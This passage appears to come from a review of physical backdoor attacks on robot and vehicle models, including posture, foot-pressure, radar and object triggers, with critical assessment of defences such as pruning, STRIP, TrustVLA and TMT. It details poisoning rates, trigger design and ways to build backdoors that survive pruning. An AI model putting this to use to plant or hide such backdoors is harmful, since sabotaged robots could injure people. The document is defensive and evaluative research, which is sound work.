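They minimised this with a genetic algorithm. It starts with 50 random offsets, keeps the best, blends them and adds small random changes, then repeats for 300 generations. The search took about two hours per task. A simple grid search also found offsets that worked 80% to 85% of the time, compared with 88% to 92% for the genetic algorithm, so the attack does not depend on finding one special position.

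The researchers created the attacker's movements by reversing every movement in the original recording. If the operator moved a joint 5 degrees one way, the poisoned version moved it 5 degrees the other way. On SmolVLA, a small open policy, using random movements instead lowered the attack's success rate to between 68% and 76%, and the robot also completed fewer ordinary tasks.

The researchers ran the physical test on an SO-101, a cheap 3D-printable arm, using five tasks such as opening a drawer and inserting a peg. They poisoned 10% of the 100 recordings for each task. They then tested five models, with 100 trials per task. The attack's success rate ranged from 89.5% to 98.3% and was above 90% in 24 of the 25 combinations of model and task. When the arm started from its normal position, the backdoored models' task completion rate was at most 3.7 percentage points lower than that of clean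 models.

### How much of this is the backdoor?

Guo and colleagues count an attack as successful when the task fails, but they do not report how often a clean model fails from the trigger position. They need this comparison because a new starting position can disrupt a clean model too. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) changed the arm's starting pose in the LIBERO simulator, and the share of tasks completed fell from 94.2% to 6.6% for π0 and from 76.5% to 4.1% for OpenVLA. Those changes may have been larger than the offsets in *State Backdoor*, which does not give their size in degrees.

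Their results on OpenVLA are especially hard to interpret. The attack succeeded 92% to 95% of the time, but the standard version of *OpenVLA* (2024) takes a single image and no proprioceptive readings. The researchers may have added a proprioceptive input without describing it. If they didn't, the model must have responded to the arm's appearance in the image, or failed because the arm was in an unfamiliar position.

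Some of the simulated results also make little sense as failure rates. On the long LIBERO tasks, a backdoored model called ACT completed 48.3% of its tasks without the trigger and failed 51.7%. With the trigger, the attack's reported success rate was 45.7%. If that figure is the share of failed tasks, the robot failed slightly less often with the trigger than without it.

Another test by Guo and colleagues gives better evidence that the models learned the trigger. They tested whether a starting position could serve as a watermark, to prove that someone had trained a model on a particular dataset. They ranked several candidate positions by how closely the model's behaviour matched the planted response, and the true trigger came first about 97% of the time.

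In *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off*, Syeda and Elmahallawy (2026) reproduced the attack on SmolVLA with 20% of the demonstrations poisoned. They tested it on recorded data rather than a moving arm, and counted a success only when the model's first movement was close to the one the attacker had chosen, which is stricter than counting any failure. The attack succeeded 86% of the time on one dataset and 74% on another. On clean inputs, 99% of outputs did not match the attacker's movement.

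An arm leaves its starting position as soon as it moves, so the trigger might last for only one decision. That could still be enough, because a few reversed movements may take the arm somewhere the training data did not cover. Syeda and Elmahallawy kept the trigger active by giving the model the false starting angles at every step, whatever the arm's real position.

### Who sets the starting position

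Guo and colleagues assume that the attacker is a maintenance technician, who has good reason to calibrate the arm and reset its joints. A technician could sabotage a robot in many simpler ways, but a slightly different starting position leaves no foreign object or damage. Changing the saved home position would also make the arm start every task in the trigger position. An outsider would usually find it much easier to use an object as the trigger, such as a mug left on a table.

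Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability*, assume instead that the attacker can change what a robot's camera records but not its other readings. They therefore designed printed patches that work whatever those readings are, and tested them on a real TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot.

Nobody has measured how often normal variation in a robot's starting joint angles would activate the backdoor in *State Backdoor*. The rate depends on how closely all six joints have to match their trigger values. If each joint's starting angle varies evenly and independently over a range of 20 degrees, and the backdoor needs every joint to be within 2 degrees of its trigger value, the chance of a match is (4/20)⁶, or about 1 in 16,000. If the model has learned to respond to only one joint, the chance is 1 in 5.

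The search favours small offsets, which makes the trigger harder to notice but also closer to the arm's normal starting positions. In a factory where the arm always starts in the same place, the backdoor might rarely activate by accident until the arm's calibration drifts. After that, it could activate on every run.

Similar behaviour can arise without an attacker. Jung and Park trained a simulated humanoid robot to pick up an apple with the nearer hand. From one starting posture, it repeatedly favoured its right hand even when the apple was on the left. Swapping two right-arm joint values between this posture and another could create or remove the preference. The preference resembles the "natural trojans" that Reese and colleagues found in other models. An investigator could easily mistake a planted posture trigger for such a quirk.

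### A posture that needs a second cue

An attacker can prevent accidental activation by requiring another cue besides posture. Syeda and Elmahallawy combined the posture trigger with a pattern in the image, a word in the instruction, or both. The word "[DISRUPT]" turns the attack on, and "[RESTORE]" keeps it off even when the other cues are present.

They poisoned 20% of the demonstrations in two datasets and tested SmolVLA on 100 recorded frames from each. In the table, the first figure is for sorting cubes and the second for placing a toy brick in a box.

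| Cues required | Success with all cues | Success with cues missing or "[RESTORE]" |
|---|---|---|
| Posture and image | 79%, 43% | 0%, 46% |
| Posture and word | 67%, 66% | 0%, 0% |
| Posture, image and word | 71%, 63% | 0%, 0% |

The combination of posture and image failed on the second dataset because part of the trigger worked about as well as the whole. The versions with a word were more selective, but the zeros mean only that the model's first movement was not close to the attacker's. An accidental match in posture could still disrupt the robot's work. When the posture-and-word model for sorting cubes received the posture without either word, only 24% of its outputs were close to normal, compared with 95% when it received the posture with "[RESTORE]".

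None of these triggers was physical in the tests. The researchers fed the false joint angles directly into the model and added checkerboard noise to each frame as the image trigger. A photograph shows a real DOFBOT Pro arm missing an object after "[DISRUPT]", but the researchers had scripted that movement and were not running a poisoned model. Someone could set a real arm to the starting posture, but no one has shown that this activates the combined backdoor.

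### A patch of stones underfoot

An attacker can affect a legged robot's footing without touching the robot, by changing the ground it walks on. *STEPTRIGGER* (Zhang, Obidov and Yang, 2026) uses a dense patch of small stones or low spikes to trigger a backdoor in the planner of a simulated four-legged robot, the Unitree Go1. The simulated room contains a green sphere as a harmless target and a blue cylinder that stands in for a person. After the robot crosses the patch, the backdoored planner is meant to send it towards the cylinder.

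Walking makes the force on each foot rise and fall, so a simple force threshold would not work. Software first estimates the normal pattern on flat ground, then measures departures from it, such as repeated small spikes or an uneven load between the supporting legs. It flags suspicious events and keeps the flag on briefly, because the planner might otherwise miss an event that occurs between two decisions.

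The planner, a fine-tuned version of the vision-language model Qwen3-VL, receives these pressure features along with information about nearby objects, the map and possible destinations. It then chooses where the robot should go. Separate software plans the path and moves the legs.

A flag alone must not trigger the attack, because starting abruptly or rubbing against a wall can also raise one. Zhang and colleagues therefore collected 1,311 examples of harmless pressure events and paired them with normal destinations. Of the 2,686 examples in total, only 124 (4.6%) came from the patch and had the cylinder as the destination. They repeated these 124 six times and left out some of the others, so that poisoned examples made up 30% of the final training set.

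They tested the planner offline on 240 stored inputs, 80 of each kind:

| Input | Correct outputs | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Normal walking | 79 of 80 stayed harmless | 98.75% |
| Harmless pressure event | 74 of 80 stayed harmless | 92.50% |
| Crossing the patch | 61 of 80 chose the attack | 76.25% |

Zhang and colleagues appear to have used all 124 patch examples in their dataset for training, so it is unclear where the 80 in the test came from, although they describe the test inputs as held out. If the planner was trained on those 80, the 76.25% figure would overstate how well it recognises a new crossing.

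They argue that the attack would succeed more often in a full run, because the planner makes several decisions while the robot crosses the patch. With three independent decisions, the chance of at least one activation would rise from 76% to 99%. But by the same reasoning, the chance of a false activation during a harmless event of the same length would rise from 7.5% to 21%.

False activations could also accumulate during normal walking. One error in 80 is too little data to estimate the rate reliably, but if that rate is typical and the planner decides every ten seconds, the robot would head for a person four or five times an hour.

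The planner may also have learned the patch's location rather than the pressure it produced. The researchers labeled an example as an attack only if the pressure event happened inside the patch, and the planner had map information that could reveal the robot's position. They do not report testing the robot with the patch moved, or on the same spot with the stones removed.

In some simulated runs, the robot turned towards the cylinder after crossing the stones. Zhang and colleagues give no success rate, partly because the robot's route did not always cross the patch. A real patch would need careful design, since sparse stones may produce too weak a signal and tall ones may make the robot fall. Outdoors, an ordinary gravel path might activate the backdoor.

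Other work on walking robots alters the sensor readings directly. *Angel or Demon* (2026) includes triggers in which the attacker sets a simulated robot's motion sensor reading to a chosen value. These triggers are digital, because the robot's body does not move as the readings indicate.

### Past actions and traffic as triggers

A robot's recent commands can also serve as a trigger. In *Silent Sabotage*, Obidov, Akki and colleagues (2026) tested this on simulated four-legged robots that a language model steered out of a room. A hidden instruction told the model to stop the robot if its action history contained "turn clockwise, strafe right, strafe left".

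The attack stopped the robot from leaving in 269 of 270 runs across three robots, three language models and three rooms. In the remaining run, the robot left before the attack began. But the researchers inserted the sequence into the history by hand, so the robot never had to perform it. As in one version of TrojanRobot, they also wrote the rule into the model's instructions instead of training it in, so the result mainly shows that the models follow instructions reliably.

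Without the inserted sequence, the robots left the room in 240 of 270 runs. The study does not report how often they would have done so without the hidden rule, or whether any of the 30 failures happened because a robot performed the sequence by chance.

Another driver can put a self-driving car into a trigger state. In *Stop-and-Go* (2020), the trigger is a plausible combination of vehicle positions and speeds. In *Physical Backdoor Trigger Activation of Autonomous Vehicle using Reachability Analysis* (2023), Li, Wang and colleagues worked out how the driver in front could create such a combination. In their example, the driver brakes to set off a backdoor that makes the car behind accelerate into them, then claims on the insurance.

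The researchers used simulated traffic to learn how the victim's car responds, then calculated the speeds and distances from which the driver in front could bring it into the trigger state. From those starting points, the method worked almost every time in simulation. The driver needs no access to the victim's car during the attack, but someone must have poisoned its training earlier.

This is closer to the skeleton attack, in which a person activates the backdoor by bending sideways. Movement is the trigger in both, but a person can bend whenever they like. When the trigger depends on the victim robot's body, the attacker has to position the robot, change the ground beneath it or provoke it into moving.

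One advantage of using a robot's own body as a trigger is that the robot's sensors can measure it directly. In the physical skeleton test, a nod was the least reliable trigger. A robot arm has sensors that measure its joint angles, so a much smaller movement could be enough to activate a backdoor.

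## Which defences work, and against what

A defender usually knows neither the trigger nor the target, and may not know whether the model has a backdoor. Most defences therefore depend on side effects of the backdoor, such as unusual neuron activity. The defender can look for these side effects in the data before training, in the finished model, or in each input while the model is running. Someone who downloads a finished model normally can't check its training data, so they have only the last two options.

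Researchers developed many of these methods when they tested backdoors mainly with digital triggers. These methods rely on side effects that physical triggers often lack.

### Before training: finding the poisoned examples

Suppose the images labeled "speed limit" include some stop signs with stickers. A model trained on them will probably have different internal features for the two groups, so the features in this class vary most along a line from one group to the other. In a method called spectral signatures, the defender gives each image the score

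$$s_i = \big((h_i - \bar h)\cdot v\big)^2$$

where *h*ᵢ is the set of features for image *i*, *h̄* is the average for its class, and *v* is the direction of greatest variation. The defender removes the images with the highest scores and retrains the model. Activation clustering rests on a similar assumption. The defender splits the neuron activations of each class into two clusters and checks whether one of them contains the poison.

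A study that used sunglasses, bandanas and other accessories to fool face recognition tested both methods on its six working triggers, with 25% of the training photographs poisoned. Spectral signatures found 41% to 45% of the poisoned photographs. Removing the flagged photographs and retraining lowered the attack's success rate by less than 2%, probably because the poisoned photographs left behind amounted to about 14% of the original training set. In a side experiment on object recognition, a smiley-face sticker worked more than 90% of the time with only 10% of the training images poisoned.

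Activation clustering found 41% to 54% of the poisoned photographs, but its false-positive rate was 58% to 74%. If that rate is the share of clean photographs it flagged, the method was more likely to flag a clean photograph than a poisoned one.

Both methods depend on the trigger activating different neurons than clean inputs do. With the accessories, neuron activations for clean and triggered photographs correlated at 0.33 to 0.86. The researchers suggest that this is because the triggers are real objects, which, unlike a square of coloured pixels, may resemble things in ordinary photographs.

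A person can spot many dirty-label examples by looking at them, but in the clean-label attack on lane detectors, the traffic cones appear only after the training software has shrunk the image. A developer could inspect the shrunken images, or crop and rotate the originals at random so that the planted pixels no longer line up. The paper on this attack suggests both defences but does not test them. It does test a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbours, but the trigger was still present in the example shown.

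Records of who supplied and labelled each example would make it easier to remove poisoned data once an attack is discovered, though they would not reveal the trigger. In the face-recognition experiment with a simulated crowdworker, deleting that worker's photographs would have removed all the poison. Records would help much less against *MIRAGE*, because the attacker only leaves an object in the street and a trustworthy company records it. No one appears to have tested this defence on a physical backdoor.

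### Adding correctly labeled triggers

A defender who can guess the kind of trigger can add correctly labeled examples of it. Suppose the training data contains *n*<sub>f</sub> false examples and *n*<sub>c</sub> correct ones that the model cannot tell apart. The usual training loss is lowest when the model gives the attacker's answer the probability

$$p = \frac{n_f}{n_f + n_c}$$

so the correct answer becomes more likely only when the correct examples outnumber the false ones. For the radar attack, which probably used about 460 poisoned recordings, a defender might need a similar number of recordings of people wearing metal plates.

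The best evidence comes from the lidar attack that places a bag on a car's roof. The defence helped, but the detector still missed about three-quarters of the cars with the bag.

The method could also help the attacker. Correctly labeled examples of objects that only resemble the trigger, like the extra bandanas in face recognition, reduce accidental activation, which could make the backdoor harder to discover.

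Bi and colleagues propose two defences for radar but tested neither. The first is to add correctly labelled heatmaps to the training data, with reflectors in the positions an attacker would be most likely to choose. A generative model could produce versions for other distances and orientations. The second is to train a separate model to detect reflectors. This model would need the person's position and orientation, because a reflector's echo depends on both.

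### After training: reconstructing the trigger

Neural Cleanse is a method for checking a finished classifier. For each class *y*, the defender searches for the smallest patch that makes the model assign any image to that class:

$$\min_{m,\,\Delta}\;\; \sum_{x} L\big(f((1-m)\,x + m\,\Delta),\; y\big) + \lambda \lVert m \rVert_1$$

The pattern Δ is the content of the patch, and the mask *m* determines where it covers the image *x*. The last term penalises large masks. If one class needs a much smaller patch than the others, the defender suspects that class is the target of a backdoor. The method converts the difference into an anomaly score and counts a score above 2 as a detection.

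On face recognition, Neural Cleanse detected the backdoor in 60% of models with dot stickers as the trigger, 30% with white tape and 10% with sunglasses. It missed every model with a bandana or either of the two tattoos. A bandana covers much of the face, so a patch that imitates it may not be small enough for Neural Cleanse to flag. The tattoos were small, so size can't be the whole explanation. Their position and appearance in the photograph change with pose and lighting, and perhaps no single fixed patch could imitate every version.

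Defences that reconstruct the trigger can't be applied to some systems. They require a target class, but a lane detector outputs points on a line. The paper on the skeleton attack also describes these defences as incompatible with its attack, and does not test them.

### After training: removing neurons

*BadNets* found neurons that were active only when the trigger was present. *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) bases a defence on this observation. The defender runs clean inputs through the model and records each neuron's average activity. They then remove neurons, starting with the least active, until accuracy on clean inputs falls too far.

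Liu and colleagues tested this on three backdoors with digital triggers: sunglasses pasted onto faces, a noise pattern added to spoken digits, and a sticker pasted onto road signs. They pruned only the last convolutional layer and stopped when clean accuracy had dropped by more than 4%. The attacks' success rates fell from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for speech, and from 98% to 35% for road signs.

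An attacker who expects pruning can design a backdoor to withstand it. The attacker trains a clean network, removes its idle neurons and trains the rest on poisoned data, which forces the backdoor into neurons that the model also needs for clean inputs. The attacker then puts the idle neurons back as decoys, which a defender who prunes the network removes first. In face recognition, clean accuracy had dropped below 23% by the time pruning disabled this backdoor.

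Retraining on clean data has the opposite weakness, because a neuron that outputs zero for every clean input receives no gradient and keeps its weights. Liu and colleagues therefore pruned first and then retrained. The table shows the attack success rates.

| Backdoor | Attack | No defence | Retraining only | Pruning and retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | Ordinary | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Faces | Designed to defeat pruning | 99.8% | 0% | 0% |
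| Speech | Ordinary | 77% | 43.5% | 2% |
| Speech | Designed to defeat pruning | 78% | 52% | 0% |
| Road signs | Ordinary | 99.1% | 92.1% | 28.8% |
| Road signs | Designed to defeat pruning | 89.9% | 41.9% | 36.6% |

The combination hardly affected clean accuracy. The road-sign rates are higher partly because any wrong label counted as a success for the attacker.

Pruning did much worse against the lane-detector backdoor triggered by traffic cones. Removing a few neurons left the backdoor intact, and removing more damaged lane detection both with and without the cones. The backdoor wasn't designed to defeat pruning, but it may have shared neurons with ordinary lane detection from the start. Cones are common in road scenes, so a detector may already have features for them.

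The combination also failed on robot policies. In *TrustVLA*, Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026) applied it to a policy with a backdoor called INFUSE, from *Inject Once Survive Later*, and the policy then failed all 500 simulated tasks in one set even without the trigger. They also compared each backdoored policy with the clean model it was made from and reset the 20% of modules that had changed most. This barely affected BadVLA. After the reset, the INFUSE policy completed 77% of triggered tasks in one set but only 1% in another.

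### Three defences against a sideways bend

The paper that introduced the skeleton attack tests two repair methods and one run-time check against it. CLP prunes channels (groups of neurons) whose output can change sharply in response to a small change in input, on the assumption that a backdoor needs such channels. D-BR sorts the training recordings into clean, poisoned and uncertain, then trains the model to forget the poisoned ones and relearn the clean ones.

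The table shows the attack's success rate for one of the three classifiers, INFO-GCN.

| Defence | 0.5% of training data poisoned | 1% poisoned | 2% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.99% | 92.49% | 99.20% |
| CLP | 87.83% | 92.46% | 99.05% |
| D-BR | 85.03% | 91.87% | 99.15% |

The results were similar for the other two classifiers. CLP never lowered the success rate by more than 0.3 percentage points, and D-BR sometimes raised it slightly.

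CLP assumes that a backdoor relies on unusually sensitive channels, which suits a tiny patch of pixels that must have a large effect on the output. A sideways bend already changes the positions of 16 joints, so the classifier doesn't need such channels to detect it. CLP may also have removed hardly any channels from these networks at the default settings the researchers used. The main paper does not report how many it removed, or how accurate the classifiers were afterwards. D-BR can only work if it identifies the poisoned recordings, and a bend during another action may look like normal variation between people.

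These tests covered only one trigger, a digital version of bending, and one dataset, NTU RGB+D. They don't show how the defences would perform against nodding, which moves only one joint, or against a clean-label attack.

### During operation: disturbing the input

STRIP checks each input while the model is running. The defender blends it with *N* random clean images and calculates the average entropy of the model's answers:

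$$H = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{k} p_{n,k}\,\log p_{n,k}$$

Here *p*<sub>n,k</sub> is the probability of class *k* for blend *n*. Blending normally spreads the probability across classes, which gives a high entropy. If a strong trigger survives the blending, the model still assigns a high probability to the attacker's class, and the entropy stays low.

When set to reject 5% of clean photographs in the face-recognition tests, STRIP caught 41% of photographs with sunglasses as the trigger, 39% with a bandana and only 11% with an outline tattoo. A tattoo on a cheek fades when the photograph is blended with another face, whereas a bright square of pixels stays visible. In the skeleton test, STRIP could not separate clean recordings from poisoned ones because their entropies overlapped too much. It can't be used in this form on lane detectors, because they don't output class probabilities.

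Defenders can also blur or compress every input to try to destroy the trigger. In face recognition, the sunglasses and bandana triggers often kept working even when blurring, compression or noise visibly reduced the model's accuracy. Fu and colleagues tried compression and noise on two robot backdoors, and the robots still failed every task when the trigger was present. Training a backdoor to work in rain and from various distances also prepares it for this defence.

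### Erasing a trigger from a robot's view

After an alarm, two defences from 2026 remove the suspected trigger from the camera image and let the robot continue instead of stopping.

Li, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *When Attention Betrays*, found that triggers had little effect on the early layers of a backdoored policy, but attracted attention in the later ones. Their defence, Bera, uses the model's visual tokens, which are sets of features that each represent a small patch of the image. For each token *b*, it calculates the distance from the tokens of successful clean runs:

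$$s = (b-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(b-\mu)$$

where μ is the average clean token and Σ describes how clean tokens vary. Bera marks a patch as suspicious if this distance is large and the patch also receives unusually strong attention in the middle and later layers. A second network fills in the marked patches from their surroundings, and the policy chooses its movements from the repaired image.

In the physical test, a two-armed robot with a camera on its head was tested 30 times on each of four tasks, such as grasping a drink can. The trigger was a checkerboard covering 10% of the camera's view, and the backdoor caused dangerous movements, such as hitting the table. Bera lowered the attack's success rate from 90–97% to 3–13% on two policies, OpenVLA and DexGraspVLA. When the trigger was absent, Bera reduced the number of successful trials by at most one in 30.

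Preventing the dangerous movement did not always let the robot complete its task. With the checkerboard present, DexGraspVLA completed 74% of its tasks on average after the repair. Bera was also less effective against a red bottle cap than against the checkerboard or a circular block. Li and colleagues think this is because the cap fits naturally into the scene. A cap is closer to what a real attacker would choose, so the checkerboard results probably overstate how well Bera protects the robot.

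TrustVLA comes from an overlapping team and checks more carefully whether it has found the right patch. It first estimates the model's uncertainty about each patch at each layer,

$$u = \frac{V}{E + 2V}$$

where *V* is the number of words and symbols the model can output, and *E* adds up the model's support for each of them. In the backdoored policies, a trigger made the uncertainty low and almost the same across the whole image. TrustVLA combines several such signs into a risk score and raises an alarm if the score exceeds a limit set from clean runs.

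TrustVLA then finds patches that receive more attention in the late layers than in the model as a whole, and covers them one group at a time. If covering a group returns the risk score to normal, TrustVLA fills in those patches and lets the robot continue. If no group of up to 16 of the 256 patches has this effect, the robot should stop.

In simulation, OpenVLA policies with the BadVLA backdoor completed none of their tasks when the trigger was present. With the TrustVLA defence, they completed 84% to 98%, depending on the set of tasks. TrustVLA detected 1,989 of 2,000 triggered runs and raised no alarms in 2,000 clean ones. Its results against the INFUSE backdoor were slightly better.

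The physical test used a newer policy, π0.5, with a purple wooden block as the trigger. The table shows how many of 30 attempts succeeded.

| Task | Clean policy | Backdoored, no trigger | Backdoored, trigger | Trigger and TrustVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put strawberries in a bowl | 26 | 17 | 1 | 15 |
| Place and stack blocks | 30 | 28 | 1 | 24 |

This is good evidence that the defence can work with a real object. But both attacks are meant to make a task fail, and both triggers fit in a small part of the image. *FlowHijack* describes triggers such as an open drawer or a person in a plaid shirt, which may be too large for TrustVLA's limit of 16 patches. Removing a drawer from the image could also make the arm hit it.

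### Two detectors that read the policy's internal state

*TMT* presents a defence with two detectors that learn from clean runs of the backdoored policy. The defence doesn't need to find the trigger in the image.

The first learns what the policy's input tokens normally look like. During training, software mixes a set of clean tokens *X* with random noise ε:

$$Z = (1-t)X + t\varepsilon$$

A network *f* learns to predict the difference ε − *X* from this mixture, the mixing level *t*, and the average *c* of the tokens from the policy's previous decision. When *t* is zero, the network receives the tokens without any noise. The noise it would have to predict averages zero, so its best prediction is −*X*. The detector's score is the remaining error:

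$$s_M = \frac{\lVert X + f(X, 0; c)\rVert^2}{Nd}$$

where *N* is the number of tokens and *d* is the number of features in each. The error is small for familiar tokens and larger for unusual ones.

The second detector learns how the tokens normally change from one layer of the policy to the next. If *H*<sub>ℓ</sub> contains the tokens at layer ℓ, a network *g* predicts the change

$$\Delta_\ell = \frac{H_{\ell+1}-H_\ell}{\sigma_\ell}$$

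where σ<sub>ℓ</sub> adjusts for the typical size of changes at that layer. The detector averages the largest prediction errors. TMT raises an alarm when either detector's score exceeds its limit.

The researchers trained the detectors on three tasks from LIBERO-10 and tested them on others. They compared TMT with ten other methods, including their own adaptations of STRIP and of RND, a general anomaly detector that they applied to the robot's state readings. The table shows the share of triggered runs that each method detected in simulation, with the false-alarm rate on clean runs in brackets.

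| Method | BadVLA | GoBA | DropVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| TMT | 100% (0.57%) | 83.43% (8.57%) | 73.6% (0%) |
| TrustVLA | 100% (0.57%) | 18% (50.86%) | 0.4% (0.4%) |
| STRIP | 22.57% (0%) | 4% (0%) | 0.8% (2%) |
| RND | 1.43% (8.57%) | 0.57% (37.43%) | 16.8% (30.4%) |

TrustVLA was as good as TMT against BadVLA, but nearly useless against GoBA and DropVLA. Even with clean examples of every task, it detected only 18.6% of GoBA runs and 10% of DropVLA runs, so unfamiliar tasks are not the main reason for these failures. A robot that carries a toxic box competently may not show the signs of confusion that TrustVLA relies on.

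Only GoBA used a simulated object as its trigger. BadVLA used a white patch, and DropVLA used a digital red dot together with the word "carefully". The researchers call the comparison post hoc, so they may have chosen some of the settings after seeing earlier results.

A false-alarm rate of 8.57% would be hard to accept in practice. If one run in 1,000 contained a trigger, then in 100,000 runs TMT would detect 83 of the 100 attacks but also raise about 8,600 false alarms. Only about one alarm in 100 would be real, and operators might soon start ignoring the alarms.

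An alarm may also come too late. TMT detected BadVLA immediately and GoBA after 0.28 decisions on average, early enough to stop the arm before it grasps the box. TMT took an average of 5.68 decisions to detect DropVLA, and each decision produces a series of movements. DropVLA's backdoor opens the gripper almost as soon as the trigger appears, so the alarm would often come after the robot had dropped the object.

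The results on unfamiliar tasks also depend on an earlier attack. The second detector monitors only one step between layers. TMT selects this step only after the first detector flags a suspicious run on a familiar task, choosing the step where that run differed most from clean ones. On unfamiliar tasks, the first detector alone found only 0.57% of GoBA runs and 15.2% of DropVLA runs. An attacker who first used the trigger during an unfamiliar task would therefore probably go undetected, unless the attack was as disruptive as BadVLA.

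The physical test used a WidowX arm running π0.5. When an aubergine was on the table, the backdoored policy grasped a knife instead of the carrot the user had asked for. The researchers trained the detectors on two tasks and tested them on two others, with 30 runs per task. TMT detected every attack and raised no false alarms.

RND, a much simpler method that used only the robot's state readings, did equally well in this test, apparently because the arm moved very differently during an attack. The test therefore shows that detection can work on a real arm, but not that it needs TMT's more complex detectors.

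### Repairing a policy once the trigger is known

*TMT* also describes a way to remove a backdoor. The defender sets up two copies of a simulated scene, one with the trigger and one without. The backdoored policy π chooses movements from the clean scene, and the software carries them out in both. A copy of the policy, π<sub>ψ</sub>, then learns to make the same movements in either scene:

$$\min_\psi\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\lVert \pi_\psi(o,u) - \pi(o,u)\rVert^2 + \lVert \pi_\psi(\tilde o,u) - \pi(o,u)\rVert^2\Big]$$

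where *o* and *õ* are the observations without and with the trigger, and *u* is the instruction. With the trigger present, the share of tasks completed rose from almost zero to between 92.2% and 95.5% for the three attacks. Performance without the trigger changed by at most 2.2 percentage points.

This method doesn't require a clean policy, but the defender must already have the trigger to put it in the training scenes. It is therefore useful after an investigation has identified the object, but not for cleaning a policy that merely seems suspicious. An alarm from TMT isn't enough, because it doesn't identify the trigger. TrustVLA might help identify it, since it marks a region of the image, but only for attacks it can detect.

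### Posture, terrain and materials

Bera and TrustVLA can only erase things from an image, so they can't repair an input whose trigger is a joint angle or a pattern of foot pressure. The table lists defences that might work against such triggers, along with those that researchers have tested.

| Trigger | Possible defence | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Arm's starting posture | Compare joint angles with a trusted home position | Inferred |
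| Arm's starting posture | TMT, if the policy receives posture readings | Inferred |
| Stones under a robot's feet | Anomaly detector for foot pressure | Inferred |
| Metal plate seen by radar | Reflector detector, or correctly labeled examples | Proposed by Bi and colleagues, untested |
| Coated plate seen by lidar | Correctly labeled examples | Inferred from the test with roof objects |
| Bag on a car roof seen by lidar | Correctly labeled examples | Tested, partly effective |
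| Sideways bend | CLP, D-BR or STRIP | Tested, ineffective |

Checking the arm's starting posture against its stored home position takes little effort and would expose a technician who had moved the arm, unless the technician could also change the stored position. The check would have to flag even small deviations, because the attacker in *State Backdoor* chooses a small offset. Ordinary drift in the arm's calibration could then cause false alarms.

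TMT might detect a posture trigger because its detectors use the policy's whole internal state, not just the image. Fu and colleagues state that TrustVLA cannot reliably handle triggers outside the image. TrustVLA's risk score could still rise and stop the robot, but no one has tested this.

An anomaly detector for foot pressure would need training examples of gravel, doorsteps and collisions, or it would raise an alarm whenever the floor changed. A defender could collect harmless pressure events, as the attackers in *STEPTRIGGER* did, but a detector trained to accept gravel might also accept the attacker's patch of stones.

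For radar, Bi and colleagues also consider adding cameras or lidar, but point out that an attacker could plant physical backdoors in those too.

### Limits on what the robot may do

A separate controller can limit a robot's speed, force and reach regardless of what its policy outputs. The limits require no knowledge of the trigger and work for any sensor. They could have softened or prevented some of the movements in Bera's tests, such as hitting the table. None of the defence studies described here measured how much such limits reduce the harm from a backdoor.

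They would do little against attacks that use ordinary movements. An arm under the GoBA attack approaches, grasps and lifts an object at normal speed, and opening the gripper, as in DropVLA, is part of almost every task. *SilentDrift* relies on errors of a few millimetres. To block these attacks, the controller would need rules that depend on the situation, such as allowing the gripper to open only above a table or container. It would then need its own way to recognise tables and containers, preferably with a sensor and model that the attacker could not have poisoned.

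In a car, an independent emergency brake could override a planner that recommends accelerating towards a child, but it would not help when the attacker wants the car to brake suddenly in traffic. Stopping a robot after an alarm has a similar drawback, because anyone who knows the trigger could then halt it whenever they liked, which was the only goal of the yoga-ball attack.
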